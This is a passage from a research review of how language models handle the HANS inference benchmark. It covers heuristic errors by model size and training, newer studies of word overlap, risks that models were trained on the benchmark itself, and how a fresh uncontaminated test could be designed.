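Mueller and colleagues also tested whether models could turn statements into questions. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the model must move "haven't" to the front and leave "have" where it is. The examples in the prompt fitted both the correct rule and a simpler one that always moves the first auxiliary verb. Models trained on more code tended to apply the correct rule. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

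This advantage disappeared on HANS. When the models answered directly, CodeLlama rejected 69% of the invalid hypotheses and Llama 2 rejected 68%. Code contains many nested structures, which may help a model find the main verb of a sentence. But in the constituent cases, the label also depends on what a word like "unless" means.

Training after pretraining also seems to matter. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks written as instructions. It rejected 3% of the invalid constituent hypotheses, compared with 27% for PaLM, and its overall gap was 19 points smaller. This fits the suggestion in Song and colleagues' survey that models can learn shortcuts during instruction tuning.

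The effect of model size varies by heuristic. Yuan and colleagues report that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer directly. Consistent with this, in the LLaMA 3 series, the 8-billion-parameter model rejected 40.1% of invalid constituent hypotheses, while the 70-billion-parameter model rejected only 11.1%. But the larger model rejected more of the invalid lexical overlap hypotheses, 96.8% compared with 89.2%.

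### What is known about models of 2025 and 2026

The results by heuristic above come from models that are at least two years old. A limited literature search found no results by subcase for the frontier models of 2026, including those that reason at length before answering, although such results may exist. GPT-4's errors in 2023 and 2024 therefore do not show how current models would perform.

More recently, GPT-4o scored 82% overall in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B IT scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. These overall scores don't show which heuristic caused the errors.

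Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for the influence of shared words inside newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Their test uses an original sentence *a*, a paraphrase *p*, and a distractor *d* that shares many words with *a* but means something else. "The actor paid the doctor", "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" would be such a set. At every layer, they turned each sentence into a vector and counted a success if

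dist(*a*, *p*) < min[dist(*a*, *d*), dist(*p*, *d*)].

If all three distances were random, this would happen a third of the time. The errors were less common in later layers but occurred throughout the networks. Models trained to measure similarity in meaning were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity. They did much worse when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation, such as who was the subject and who was the object.

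These results make it plausible that word overlap still influences newer models, but they don't predict HANS scores. Rizwan and colleagues compressed each sentence into one vector, either by averaging its word vectors or by taking the last one. A prompted model can still compare individual words of the premise and hypothesis when it answers.

Two studies of language models' answers point to related weaknesses. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) used the invented verb "blorked" to test whether a reader can transfer a pattern between active and passive sentences without knowing what the verb means. People were about equally accurate on both, while the language models were reliably less accurate on passives. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on NLI tended to be lower when the premise and hypothesis shared less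 wording. Accuracy also tended to be lower for longer sentences, so overlap may not be the cause.

### Has the model seen the test?

HANS and the program that generates it have been public since 2019, so a language model may have been trained on the labelled pairs, the templates, or papers that explain how the test works. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes a similar range of contamination, from information about a benchmark to its labelled data. Papers are a likely source, since *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found benchmark items in training text that had come from blogs and papers quoting them as examples.

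Contamination would normally raise a model's HANS score, so a high score is harder to interpret than a low one. Comparing accuracy on valid and invalid hypotheses helps only in part. It would expose a model that had learned to reject short sentences about bankers and senators, because that model would reject the valid hypotheses too. But a model that had learned the templates could get both kinds right, as BERT did after training on HANS-like pairs.

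The usual checks work badly on HANS:

- **Asking the model.** Mueller and colleagues note that the chatbot Bard claimed to have seen datasets like HANS, but a chatbot can produce such a claim whether or not it is true.
- **Asking for the data.** *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) shows ChatGPT reproducing the first lines of another dataset, which people had uploaded to GitHub several times. Success reveals exposure, but failure doesn't rule it out.
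- **Searching for long strings.** *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) searched a model's training data for MNLI hypotheses of at least 13 words and found 18 of 448. A typical HANS hypothesis has three to five words, and "The actor danced" could occur in any story.
- **Searching for both sentences in one document.** *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) uses this method because two matching inputs are more likely to come from a dataset. In the subsequence and constituent cases, however, the premise already contains the hypothesis word for word, so the second match adds nothing. Exact searches also miss a familiar template with different nouns.
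- **Hiding a word.** *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* had the model Qwen3.8-27B fill in missing words from MNLI. It was right 56.3% of the time when the word could also occur in the other sentence and 29.0% when it could not, which suggests that copying explains many of the correct guesses. Every hypothesis word in HANS occurs in the premise, so a correct guess there could always be a copy.

*Lost in Inference* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on several NLI benchmarks, including HANS, and found that contamination had almost no effect. Contamination could still affect later models or those whose training data is secret.

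### What a fresh test would need

New nouns and verbs alone would not be enough, because a model may know the templates. Comparing three sets of pairs would help to separate the possibilities:

| Test pairs | What a model could reuse from HANS |
|---|---|
| Original HANS pairs | Sentences, labels and templates |
| New words in the HANS templates | Templates |
| New constructions that contradict the same heuristics | Only a general warning about such pairs |

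A drop from the first set to the second would suggest that the model has memorized individual pairs. A drop from the second to the third could mean that it has learned the templates or that the new constructions are harder, so people would have to label all three sets as a control for difficulty. Researchers would need to keep the new pairs private and avoid sending them to a company that might train on them.

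The test should also vary the question, for example by asking "Does the hypothesis follow?" in half of the trials and "Could the hypothesis be false?" in the other half. A model that prefers "yes" will then accept invalid hypotheses under the first wording and reject valid ones under the second. The test should also include pairs whose hypothesis contains a word absent from the premise, which HANS lacks.

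Separate results for each construction and label matter more than a single total. With 100 independent pairs per construction and label, the standard error of each accuracy is at most 5 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues found that pairs from one template are rarely independent, so varying the sentence structure helps more than adding sentences from the same template.
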